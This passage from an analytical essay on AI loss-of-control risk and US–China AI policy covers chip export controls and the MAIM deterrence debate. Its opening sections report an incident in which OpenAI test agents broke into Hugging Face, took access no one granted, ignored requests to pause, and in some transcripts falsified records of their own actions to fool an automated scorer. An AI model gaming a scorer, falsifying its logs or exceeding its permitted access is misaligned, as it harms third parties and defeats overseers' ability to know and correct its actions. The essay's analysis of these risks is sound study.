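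OpenAI was slow to notice its role in the Hugging Face break-in. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several such signs. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing the culprit, and a security alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to investigate. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

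This was a small-scale version of the attribution problem in RAND's exercise. For several days, the victim could not identify the attacker, and the attacker's owner did not know there had been an attack. Two friendly American companies could resolve this with a phone call, but the same delay might have been much more dangerous if the target had been a Chinese power company.

For the independent investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could study and could redact anything not already public. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they described those agents as often unreliable. Their report covers the behaviour of the agents under investigation, but not OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the company's own investigation, so information about the harm comes mostly from OpenAI.

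### How far the break-in supports the argument

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It is strong evidence for the first three steps, because capable agents pursued a goal their operators did not want and got access nobody had given them. This happened outside a laboratory experiment about misbehaviour, so after July 2026 nobody can reasonably say that such behaviour occurs only in contrived tests.

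The evidence for the fourth step is mixed. Some agents experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. This directly threatens oversight because people rely on those records to learn what an agent has done. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

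The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. An agent whose goal is a passing score has little reason to keep running after its test ends, so the incident provides almost no evidence about whether an agent with a longer-term goal would resist a shutdown.

Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI could not correct behaviour it hadn't noticed, so for about eleven days nobody was really in control of the agents. Once its staff understood what was happening, they began stopping the runs. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a strict definition, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control, and the incident fell far short of that. It harmed two companies, but not infrastructure, the armed forces or the government.

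The incident weakens the common assumption that an AI system would need a dangerous aim to be dangerous. The agents were trying to pass a test, and little in their behaviour suggests that they would have left a hospital's servers alone if the information they were looking for had been there.

### A threat without an enemy

Deterrence works by threatening something an adversary values. It is hard to see what the United States could threaten to take from an agent whose only goal is to finish its test, and punishing one copy might not deter the others. RAND's players faced this problem when they asked for an analysis of the rogue system's psychology before deciding how to deal with it.

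Security agencies, however, also prepare for dangers that nobody can deter, such as pandemics and accidents with nuclear weapons. They rely on containment, backup systems and emergency plans, and the players in RAND's exercise mostly wanted measures of this kind. The more serious problem is that officials trained to look for an enemy may see one where none exists. In the first turn of the exercise, before anyone knew the cause, players discussed some options aimed at China.

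Security thinking can also lead to calls for restraint. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop that a Canadian think tank and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office held in March 2025. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials. One scenario was a rogue superintelligence, and the recommendations included preventing anyone in the world from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable. This was probably easier to recommend because Canada has no prospect of winning the race to build these systems.

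Another difficulty is that the developer at fault may be American. The law prevents intelligence agencies from watching American companies the way they watch Chinese laboratories, and a stronger defence against Beijing would not have stopped AI agents in an OpenAI data centre. The obvious remedies for a careless domestic company are inspections, mandatory reporting and liability, all of which are forms of regulation. By March 2025, several advocacy groups had dropped such demands from their main recommendations.

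Supporters can answer that the security argument still applies to American companies. Beall told the committee that he favoured federal guardrails, and his testing programme would need access to American models to be useful. But it is easier to get people to agree that loss of control is a threat than to get a company to accept duties because of it. When Representative Ro Khanna asked about mandatory outside verification for high-risk uses, Clark said it was too early and that the government should first agree on the tests.

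Secrecy makes it harder for developers to learn from each other's accidents. Clark had told Dunn not to worry because companies publish their safety research, while Beall wanted a classified programme. Both have a point. Publishing a full account of how agents escape would help anyone who wanted to repeat it, but keeping it secret would leave other developers at risk of making the same mistake. The Hugging Face incident became public partly because the victim was a private company that announced it. Outside researchers might never learn of an accident inside a classified military project.

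A sensible compromise would keep the methods secret but require developers to disclose that an incident happened, how serious it was and what caused it. METR has proposed something similar. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

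Finally, security agencies may want the systems that are hardest to control. METR's report calls the main model in the July attack a "highly-persistent internal model". An agent that refuses to give up, finds unknown flaws in software and coordinates with hundreds of others is useful to a military cyber unit for the same reasons it is hazardous in a test. In a video published with his testimony, Mitre advised the government to look for paths to a wonder weapon and, separately, to prepare for a loss of control. Clark described the blackmail and asked for faster adoption of AI by the intelligence agencies in the same statement.

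In peacetime, as defence officials would point out, no commander wants a weapon that ignores orders, and the armed forces have often rejected equipment they could not trust. The Pentagon has also had rules for autonomous weapons since 2012, which Beall mentioned at the hearing. But commanders may accept more risk if they believe that a rival is about to deploy something better, the situation that Mitre's fifth problem describes.

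### Is the danger overdrawn?

Mahnken objected to the harm that worrying about loss of control could do, but he didn't claim that loss of control was impossible. Other sceptics can go further and argue that the July 2026 incident was an ordinary security failure with an unusual cause. IANS, a firm that advises on information security, framed it that way in the headline *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). On this view, a company ran powerful hacking tools with reduced safeguards, missed the warnings and told the wrong people, and better monitoring would have stopped the breach. In a heading in its technical report, OpenAI claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe.

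Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack on the company, also described it in measured terms. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI also found that the agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. The several hundred agents, which wasted days on a misunderstanding about their exam, were far from being able to hold off the US government.

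The sceptics are right that the gap is large. RAND's scenario does not address it, and nobody has shown how agents would keep control of the data centres they need while the owners try to shut them down. *Frontier Risk Report* comes closest to measuring the gap, and its finding on shutdown supports the sceptics.

Calling the incident a monitoring failure does less to answer the concern, though, because loss of control always involves a failure of monitoring or containment somewhere, and this one happened at a company with some of the best engineers in the field. The claim about guardrails is OpenAI's own, and METR's investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards work. OpenAI also expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon, and their users may have no monitoring at all.

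METR's estimate that agents can't resist a serious shutdown also covers only certain models. METR made it in February and March, before OpenAI had trained the model that led the attack.

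## Is the danger that China steals AI, misuses it or loses control of it?

Warnings about Chinese AI can refer to different dangers. Chinese spies might steal an American model, the Chinese government might use powerful AI to oppress its own people or coerce other countries, or a Chinese developer might lose control of a system that nobody meant to be harmful. Jack Clark was talking about accidents when he told Congress that Americans could manage the danger at home but not in China, but other people often mean theft or misuse. Speeches and submissions often combine these fears, although they rest on different assumptions and call for different policies.

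### Theft, misuse and accident

The theft argument assumes that American models are better than Chinese ones, that spies can get into the companies that build them, and that a stolen copy would be useful. The last assumption is fairly safe. A company may need months and an enormous data centre to train a model, but the finished weights fit on a few hard drives. In 2024 RAND researchers listed 38 ways of stealing them. The natural policy is to tighten security at these companies by giving fewer people access to the weights, vetting those people, and limiting how much data can leave the building.

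Security against theft doesn't stop distillation, a slower kind of copying in which a developer puts millions of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes this as a Chinese campaign to extract American capabilities. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people worried about AI and other global problems, reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Distillation uses the product as sold, so the defence is to check customers and share information about suspicious accounts. In written testimony for the House China committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan called the campaigns serious but said that they did not fully explain Chinese progress.

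The misuse argument assumes that AI will greatly strengthen whichever state has the best systems, and that the Chinese government would use that strength badly. It supports keeping a lead and limiting China's supply of chips, so that the Chinese army and police have weaker systems than their opponents. Beijing's use of AI tools in its persecution of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang is good evidence for the second premise. But face recognition and censorship don't need the most advanced chips, so export controls are a poor remedy for the abuses already happening. They make more sense against future weapons and cyberattacks.

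The accident argument assumes that Chinese developers will build systems capable of great harm, that they will be less careful than Americans, and that the harm would cross borders. It does not depend on theft or deliberate misuse. Anyone who believes it should want Chinese engineers to have the best safety methods available and the two governments to have a quick way to alert each other to problems.

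### The case that China is prone to accidents

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security made the argument about accidents in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). They began with Chernobyl, where a flawed reactor and a series of operator errors caused the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War while the superpowers worried about each other's missiles. The accident released 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb, and an authoritarian government made the crisis worse by bungling its response. Drexel and Kelley wrote that AI would not be the first case in which Beijing's desire for quick progress "invited disaster".

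China's industrial record supports their argument. In 1975 the Banqiao dam and dozens of other dams failed during a typhoon, killing tens of thousands of people, and the government kept the details secret for decades. In 2008 milk containing melamine, an industrial chemical, made about 300,000 infants ill. In 2015 explosions at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin killed 173 people.

Political pressure helps explain such disasters. Chinese officials win promotion largely by meeting their superiors' targets, so an official who opens a factory early gets the credit and may have moved on by the time it fails. Since 2017 the national plan has been to lead the world in AI by 2030, and companies and provincial governments could similarly rush to meet that target.

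Weak disclosure can then turn a small accident into a large one. Chinese officials concealed the spread of SARS in early 2003, and in January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new pneumonia. An AI developer that feared a similar reprimand might hide an escaped system until it had reached other countries' networks.

Drexel developed the argument in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025). He considered three ways the US and China could affect catastrophic AI risk: diplomatic agreements, international industry forums, and their domestic safety cultures. He thought China's deficient safety culture was probably the greatest source of danger, despite its government's regulations. He cited NotPetya as a precedent for loss of control, because the 2017 cyberattack spread out of control and eventually came back to hit Russia.

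Drexel wanted the United States to extend its lead as far as possible and to spread American AI around the world. The accident argument more naturally suggests real cooperation with Beijing, but he saw little prospect of it. He argued that if the two countries were nearly equal, they would probably race to the bottom on standards, and that countries using American systems would not import Chinese safety habits. The argument for exports is reasonable for countries such as Indonesia or Kenya, but exports would do little to make a careless laboratory in Beijing safer.

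Drexel rated the potential for cooperation on catastrophic risks as "medium-low", higher than his ratings for military AI, state surveillance and genetic engineering. He recommended more diplomacy on AI safety but wanted it to be discreet, because developing countries suspected that American talk of existential risk was a way to hold them back.

### Are Chinese developers less careful?

A list of a country's disasters is weak evidence about its safety culture unless someone compares it with other countries' lists. Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice in five months, killing 346 people, after the company hurried to compete with Airbus. China's aviation regulator grounded the plane before the American regulator did. Chinese airlines went from August 2010 to March 2022 without a major fatal crash, so the Chinese state can evidently enforce caution in an industry where it wants to.

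Some people in China seem to want caution in AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, a network of existing institutions that represents the country abroad and advises the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models.

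These efforts show that influential people in China know about the danger, but they are much weaker evidence of what engineers do under a deadline. The association's leaders credibly claim to have government support, but Carnegie found the exact relationship unclear, and an adviser can't order a company to delay a release. China requires developers to register public chatbots and assess their security, though those checks have largely concerned political content. On this evidence, Chinese safety practice is less visible than American practice, but it is harder to tell whether it is worse.

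American practice has also been less impressive than its defenders hoped. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI missed warnings of the kind that Drexel and Kelley expected a Chinese developer to miss. Afterwards it published a long account and let outside researchers examine the evidence, while a Chinese company might well have kept quiet. The comparison therefore supports the accident argument's claim about disclosure better than its claim about carelessness.

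If Chinese models are several months behind American ones, the first system capable of causing a given kind of accident will usually be American, and a larger American lead makes this more likely.

A stronger reason to worry about Chinese developers is that most of them release their best models for anyone to download. OpenAI could stop its agents in July because it ran the model on its own computers. If a downloadable model turned out to be dangerous, even a careful developer couldn't withdraw the copies. American companies also release open models, so this is a danger of open release in general, though China's leading companies currently rely on open release more.

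### Why safety advocates took up chips and locks

Chip controls and better laboratory security appeal to people who mainly want to beat China, so they were the easiest requests for a safety group to bring to the second Trump administration, which would have rejected a licensing law for American developers. Sponsors of the main chip bills in 2026 included the Republican senators Jim Banks and Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren.

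Safety advocates also had their own reasons to support chip restrictions. One was that with fewer chips, Chinese developers would take longer to reach any dangerous level of ability. The newsletter editor Joe introduced *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* by suggesting that chip restrictions might lower the chance of an AI disaster. In early November 2026, 80,000 Hours made a related argument that Chinese companies keep up partly by using American chips and American models' answers, so Washington could be more cautious at home if it cut off that help. It was responding to the common claim that the United States can't slow down for safety because China would catch up.

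Within the coalition, hawks want a longer lead in order to win, while many safety advocates want one so that developers can use some of the time for testing. Export controls could lead to either outcome, because they don't require American companies to use the extra months carefully.

Another reason was control, which some advocates already had in mind when they recommended chip policy as common ground after the election. Frontier models need thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to count than software. A system for tracking the chips could later help officials enforce limits on training or check that another country was keeping to an agreement.

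Securing a model's weights also serves two purposes. A data centre that limits outgoing data makes it harder for a spy to copy the model and for the model to copy itself to a server elsewhere. A thief who stole the weights could remove the model's safeguards and run it without the developer's monitoring, so preventing theft also helps to prevent misuse and accidents. This protection ends if the company publishes the weights.

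### How far behind is China?

How much time the controls could gain depends on the size of the gap between American and Chinese models, and estimates of that gap differ because they measure different things. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and reports how long Chinese models take to match American ones. Stanford's AI Index instead compares the performance of the best model from each country, The Next Web (2026) reported in April.

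| Measure | American advantage | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index of capabilities | 7 months on average since 2023, varying from 4 to 14 | Data to about December 2025 |
| Stanford's comparison of the best models | 2.7%, down from 17.5–31.6 percentage points in May 2023 | April 2026 |
| Dozens of tests, reported by 80,000 Hours | About 6.5 months | Early November 2026 |
| AI computing power, reported by 80,000 Hours | About 16 times as much | Early November 2026 |
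| Private investment in AI, reported by The Next Web | 23 times as much ($285.9 billion against $12.4 billion) | April 2026 |

The countries look almost level in Stanford's figure, but one could still be several months behind if the leading models all have similar scores. Epoch AI also estimates that open models have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026. That estimate compares open and closed models from any country, so it doesn't measure how far China is behind.

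The US lead over China in computing power is much larger than its lead in results. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that, based on computing power alone, China should be about 13 months behind. It attributes much of the difference between that estimate and China's shorter actual lag to distillation, which the Institute for Progress thinks closes roughly half the gap and is equivalent to having four times as many chips.

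If a sixteenfold disadvantage in computing power puts China 13 months behind, and a fourfold gain recovers half of that, then each factor of four corresponds to roughly six and a half months. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. If perfect enforcement deprived China of all those chips, it would have a third as much computing power and fall roughly five months further behind. Ending distillation entirely would set China back another six or seven months.

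The calculation is crude because it attributes China's better-than-expected results entirely to distillation, though 80,000 Hours itself calls Chinese engineers inventive. It also leaves out how China would respond. Still, it suggests that even perfect controls would gain about a year, which could be very valuable to people with a plan for using it.

### From the GAIN AI Act to the defence bill of December 2026

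Washington's record on chips was inconsistent. In 2025 Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required manufacturers to offer AI chips to American companies before selling them to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, to strip the measure from the annual defence bill.

In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, with the US government taking a 25% fee. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department reviews each licence application for such sales instead of presuming it will deny them. Few chips were shipped at first. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about ten companies had clearance by May but none had received an H200, and that in July a Commerce official described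 shipments as very few. Beijing had told its AI companies to hold off buying them, to protect China's own chip industry. Chinese firms instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the American limits.

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million advanced chips to China and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. The Pentagon accuses all four companies of links to the Chinese military. Nvidia says that the licences had strict conditions and that it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

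Renting chips was a bigger loophole than buying them. American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies use the same chips in data centres abroad. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with a trained model.

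In mid-November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security finally acted on the renting of computing power. According to the BIS (2026) announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. As The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another listed country. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre changes how it uses them. Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

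The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the rental limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The administration had therefore approved outright sales of more than a thousand times the amount that now requires a licence when a Chinese company rents it from one data centre. Safety advocates are probably more interested in the requirement that exporters keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. This is close to the monitoring of large computing users that some advocates had long wanted, though it applies only to foreign data centres and is aimed mainly at Chinese customers.

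Congress was meanwhile considering three bills, all of which were already in the Senate's version of the defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act, Banks's successor to GAIN AI, would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
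- The Match Act would have officials negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking machines to China, and then extend American controls to foreign companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML.

The bills gained momentum from a scandal. In November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a businesswoman whom US intelligence reportedly suspects of spying for China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that Beijing called the espionage claims unfounded. Nvidia reinstated Huang less than two weeks later. VOA's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO as US probes alleged chip exports* reports that officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company the woman used to lead, passed Nvidia chips to China. It also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he assumed Huang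 had not known of the suspicions about her.

In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said on 3 December that there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. The same day, the last senator whose approval was required agreed to include the bills in the final defence package, which Congress had yet to vote on. The AI Overwatch Act would leave H200 sales largely to the administration's judgement, because its ban starts with the next generation of chips.

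Opponents think the controls help China in the long run. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites with no American parts. He thinks the same thing is starting to happen with AI chips. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

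The satellite example is a good warning, but advanced chips are harder to replace. China can't buy the best chipmaking machines, and only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours. Export controls may well be encouraging a Chinese industry that will make the controls useless in ten years. An advocate who expects the most dangerous systems before then could reasonably accept that risk.

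### Where the policies conflict

Policies against theft, misuse and accidents can conflict. Protecting American laboratories means telling outsiders less about how they work, but preventing a Chinese accident may mean explaining how American engineers detect and contain a misbehaving agent. Spreading American AI abroad, as Drexel recommends, puts more chips in the foreign data centres where Chinese companies have been renting them.

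Concerns about misuse and loss of control conflict most over the value of an American lead. If China might misuse AI, a lead may be valuable in itself, because a state's power depends on what its rivals can do. But the risk of an accident in a Chinese laboratory depends on how capable the system is and how well its developers control it. An American company doesn't change either by building a better model, and may even make Chinese developers hurry.

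Slowing China down is different from speeding America up, though both increase America's lead. Export controls can postpone an accident in China, but the delay helps only if Chinese developers are more careful by the time they can build dangerous systems. If American companies find better ways to control AI in the meantime but keep them secret, a Chinese laboratory might still have the same accident, just a year later.

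Chernobyl is a better argument for openness than for a technological lead. American reactors were already safer than the Soviet design in 1986, but that did not protect the people living near the plant. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation before Moscow admitted to the accident. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents likely to cross borders, and the Soviet Union signed it. Three years later, reactor operators from both sides of the Cold War founded an association to inspect one another's plants and share lessons from failures.

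## Could the threat of sabotage restrain a race to superintelligence?

Export controls and better security can slow a rival, but a government would still have to decide what to do if the rival got close to superintelligence anyway. The fullest answer from the AI safety side came in March 2025, when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expected great powers to sabotage any project that might give one country lasting dominance, and wanted governments to turn this prospect into a system of deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

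### The authors and their audience

Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who founded the Center for AI Safety, brought the technical argument about loss of control. After his years at Google, Schmidt had chaired a national commission that advised Congress on AI and competition with China. Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which had Pentagon contracts. Both had a standing with defence officials that Hendrycks lacked, and nobody could easily call either man anti-technology.

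The press coverage shows that the alliance helped Hendrycks reach conservative readers, who had little reason to listen to a group known for warning about extinction. Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* credited the idea to Schmidt, and the headline of a Daily Caller News Foundation article, *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, didn't mention safety researchers. The coverage doesn't show that readers agreed with the paper. Hendrycks's own lobbying organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, hoped for more than coverage. Its director called the paper "a call to action" in *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation*, and the fund took the headings of its submission to the White House from the paper.

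The idea of using force against AI projects predated MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *TIME* for an international moratorium on frontier AI. He wrote that its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, which many readers thought extreme. Yudkowsky wanted force to uphold an agreement, whereas MAIM, proposed in 2025, could begin without one and was in that respect more aggressive. It sounded more moderate because it came from people who knew generals and wrote in the language of Cold War strategy.

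The alliance also reflected poorly on the paper's argument, without refuting it. Scale AI stood to gain from the military AI the paper recommended, and Hendrycks was an adviser to the company. A few months after publication, Wang left Scale AI to run a new laboratory at Meta whose declared aim was superintelligence.

### A strategy in three parts

Hendrycks and his co-authors started from three dangers: a rival state that gains a crushing military advantage, terrorists who use AI to make weapons, and an AI system that escapes control. They rejected three existing responses. They argued that leaving developers alone would address none of the dangers, and that a voluntary moratorium would collapse without enforcement. The third response was a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence first, like the Manhattan Project, but they expected China to discover it and try to stop it.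 Leopold Aschenbrenner had urged something close to this the year before, so they were also arguing against others who treated AI as a security problem.

Their alternative combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence, through MAIM, is meant for states. It can't work on terrorists, who have no data centres to lose, so nonproliferation is meant to keep advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from them. Competitiveness means building up the country's strength, for instance by making more chips at home in case a war cuts off supply from Taiwan.

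### Why a rival might attack

Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and China is not. If the Americans keep control of the system, they may soon have weapons that China can't counter, perhaps including some that undermine its nuclear deterrent. If they lose control, the system may threaten everyone, including China. Either way, Beijing has a reason to stop the project. The argument is clever because it can persuade a Chinese official who believes nothing about misalignment as well as one who completely trusts American intentions.

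Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors with hardly any human involvement. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say it is both the most likely route to dominance and a likely way to lose control. They think even American allies would be right to worry about an American recursion.

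A state that wanted to stop a recursion would escalate in steps. It would begin by spying on the project, and might then move to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and their power supply. The most severe step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side chances to back down, and each step shows that the attacker is serious.

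Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is realistic because frontier AI is hard to defend. Developers need hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from its effort to stay ahead.

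Several measures are supposed to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would tell each other which activities might provoke sabotage, and how they would escalate. They would put data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots. Eventually they would accept inspections, perhaps AI-assisted ones.

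Under MAIM, states would also refrain from protecting their AI projects too well, which conflicts with the rest of the security agenda. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists not pursuing "cybersecurity level 5" among the policies for supporters of MAIM. That level is the top of a RAND scale and means security that can withstand the most capable states. Advocates who want American model weights safe from Chinese spies are asking for something close to it. A project could try to satisfy both aims by keeping terrorists out and letting Chinese intelligence look in, but Chinese officers with that access could also copy what they found.

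### When would a state carry out the threat?

One can write a rival's decision as a simple inequality. It sabotages a project when

p × L > C + E

where p is the probability of disaster that it assigns to the project, L is the loss it would suffer, C is the cost of the sabotage, and E is the expected cost of escalation. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration and don't come from the paper.

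Suppose China would lose 100 units in a disaster. If it carried out sabotage, it would lose 2 units and run a 10% risk of a war in which it would lose another 80, so E, the expected loss from war, is 8. The total expected loss from sabotage is therefore 10, and China will sabotage a project if it thinks the probability of disaster is above 10%. Suppose also that there are two kinds of American project: ordinary ones, which have a 2% chance of ending in disaster for China, and recursions, which have a 30% chance.

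| What China knows | Probability it assigns | Expected loss (attacks above 10) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project is ordinary | 2% | 2 | China leaves it alone |
| The project is a recursion | 30% | 30 | China attacks |
| It can't tell, but thinks one project in five is a recursion | 7.6% | 7.6 | China leaves it alone, even if it is a recursion |
| It can't tell, but thinks half of them are | 16% | 16 | China attacks, even if it is ordinary |

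In the first two rows deterrence can work, because American developers can avoid an attack by not starting a recursion. In the last two rows it fails, because China cannot see what the developers are doing well enough to base its decision on it. When China is nervous, the situation looks like a crisis, and the developers gain nothing by holding back. When China is relaxed, there is no apparent crisis, but the developers can start a recursion without being attacked.

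The threat can fail even when China sees everything. If Washington convinces Beijing that any sabotage has an even chance of leading to war, China's expected loss from escalation rises to 40 and it won't attack a recursion either. It also won't attack if sabotage barely works, because an attack that removed only a fifth of the danger would spare China 6 units of loss and still cause it 10.

All of this depends on what the rival's leaders believe, and they may be wrong. Karl Mueller of RAND makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A government that fears a disarming AI-enabled attack might strike first even if such an attack is technically impossible.

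### Is there a line that both sides can recognise?

The most systematic critique, David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025), compares the proposal with seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. Nobody should be able to do what is forbidden without crossing it, the deterring side must be able to monitor it, and both sides must know where it is. The other four are that the deterring side has the means to carry out its threat, that it has the will, that the threat outweighs the possible gain, and that the other side responds to incentives.

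He thought a recursion was a bad red line. Companies automate their research bit by bit, so a developer could go from automating 30% of its research to 90% without any single step that justified an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to automate research, is also difficult. A model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at AI research, developers can't predict how good the next model will be, and they often improve a model considerably after training it.

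Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test the limit. Laws also constrain people while using vague words such as "reasonable". They add that if talks fail to make a limit clear, the first mild act of sabotage will make it clear.

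This reply works better for cyberattacks on the power grid than for AI research. Everyone can see a national blackout, so the two sides disagree at most about whether it was bad enough. They may also disagree about whether a recursion is happening at all.

### Can a rival see what is going on?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold's main objection, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), was that a rival's progress is hard to observe. The article appeared in *AI Frontiers*, which Hendrycks edits and his center funds, so he gave his critics a platform. Arnold wrote that spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms or more efficient use of data could matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in two administrations. Analysts could also err in the other direction. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud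 computing service, American analysts might mistake this for a rush towards superintelligence.

Spying is harder when development is spread out. At least a dozen American companies build frontier models, some at several sites. Arnold also thought Chinese laboratories would be harder to infiltrate than American ones. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected AI-assisted verification to help once development needed less concentrated computing, but Arnold pointed out that these tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late. Spying can also make matters worse, because an agent sent to check on a rival's progress can steal the rival's methods.

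Inspections would solve much of this, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of attack gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis called this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and so can't use that threat to obtain inspections. He thought the state would have to threaten something else, perhaps targets unrelated to AI, which would look a lot like blackmail.

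Fast progress makes all these problems more urgent. Abecassis cited people who think a recursion could go too quickly for a rival to detect it and respond. Arnold described how two nervous governments might each decide to attack first, fearing that the other would attack if it thought its rival was close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They added that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM.

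They are right about that, but a government that adopts MAIM also tells its officers that suspicion may be reason enough to attack. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead of Hugging Face in July 2026, Beijing could easily have mistaken the accident for the first stage of American sabotage.

### Would sabotage stop a determined country?

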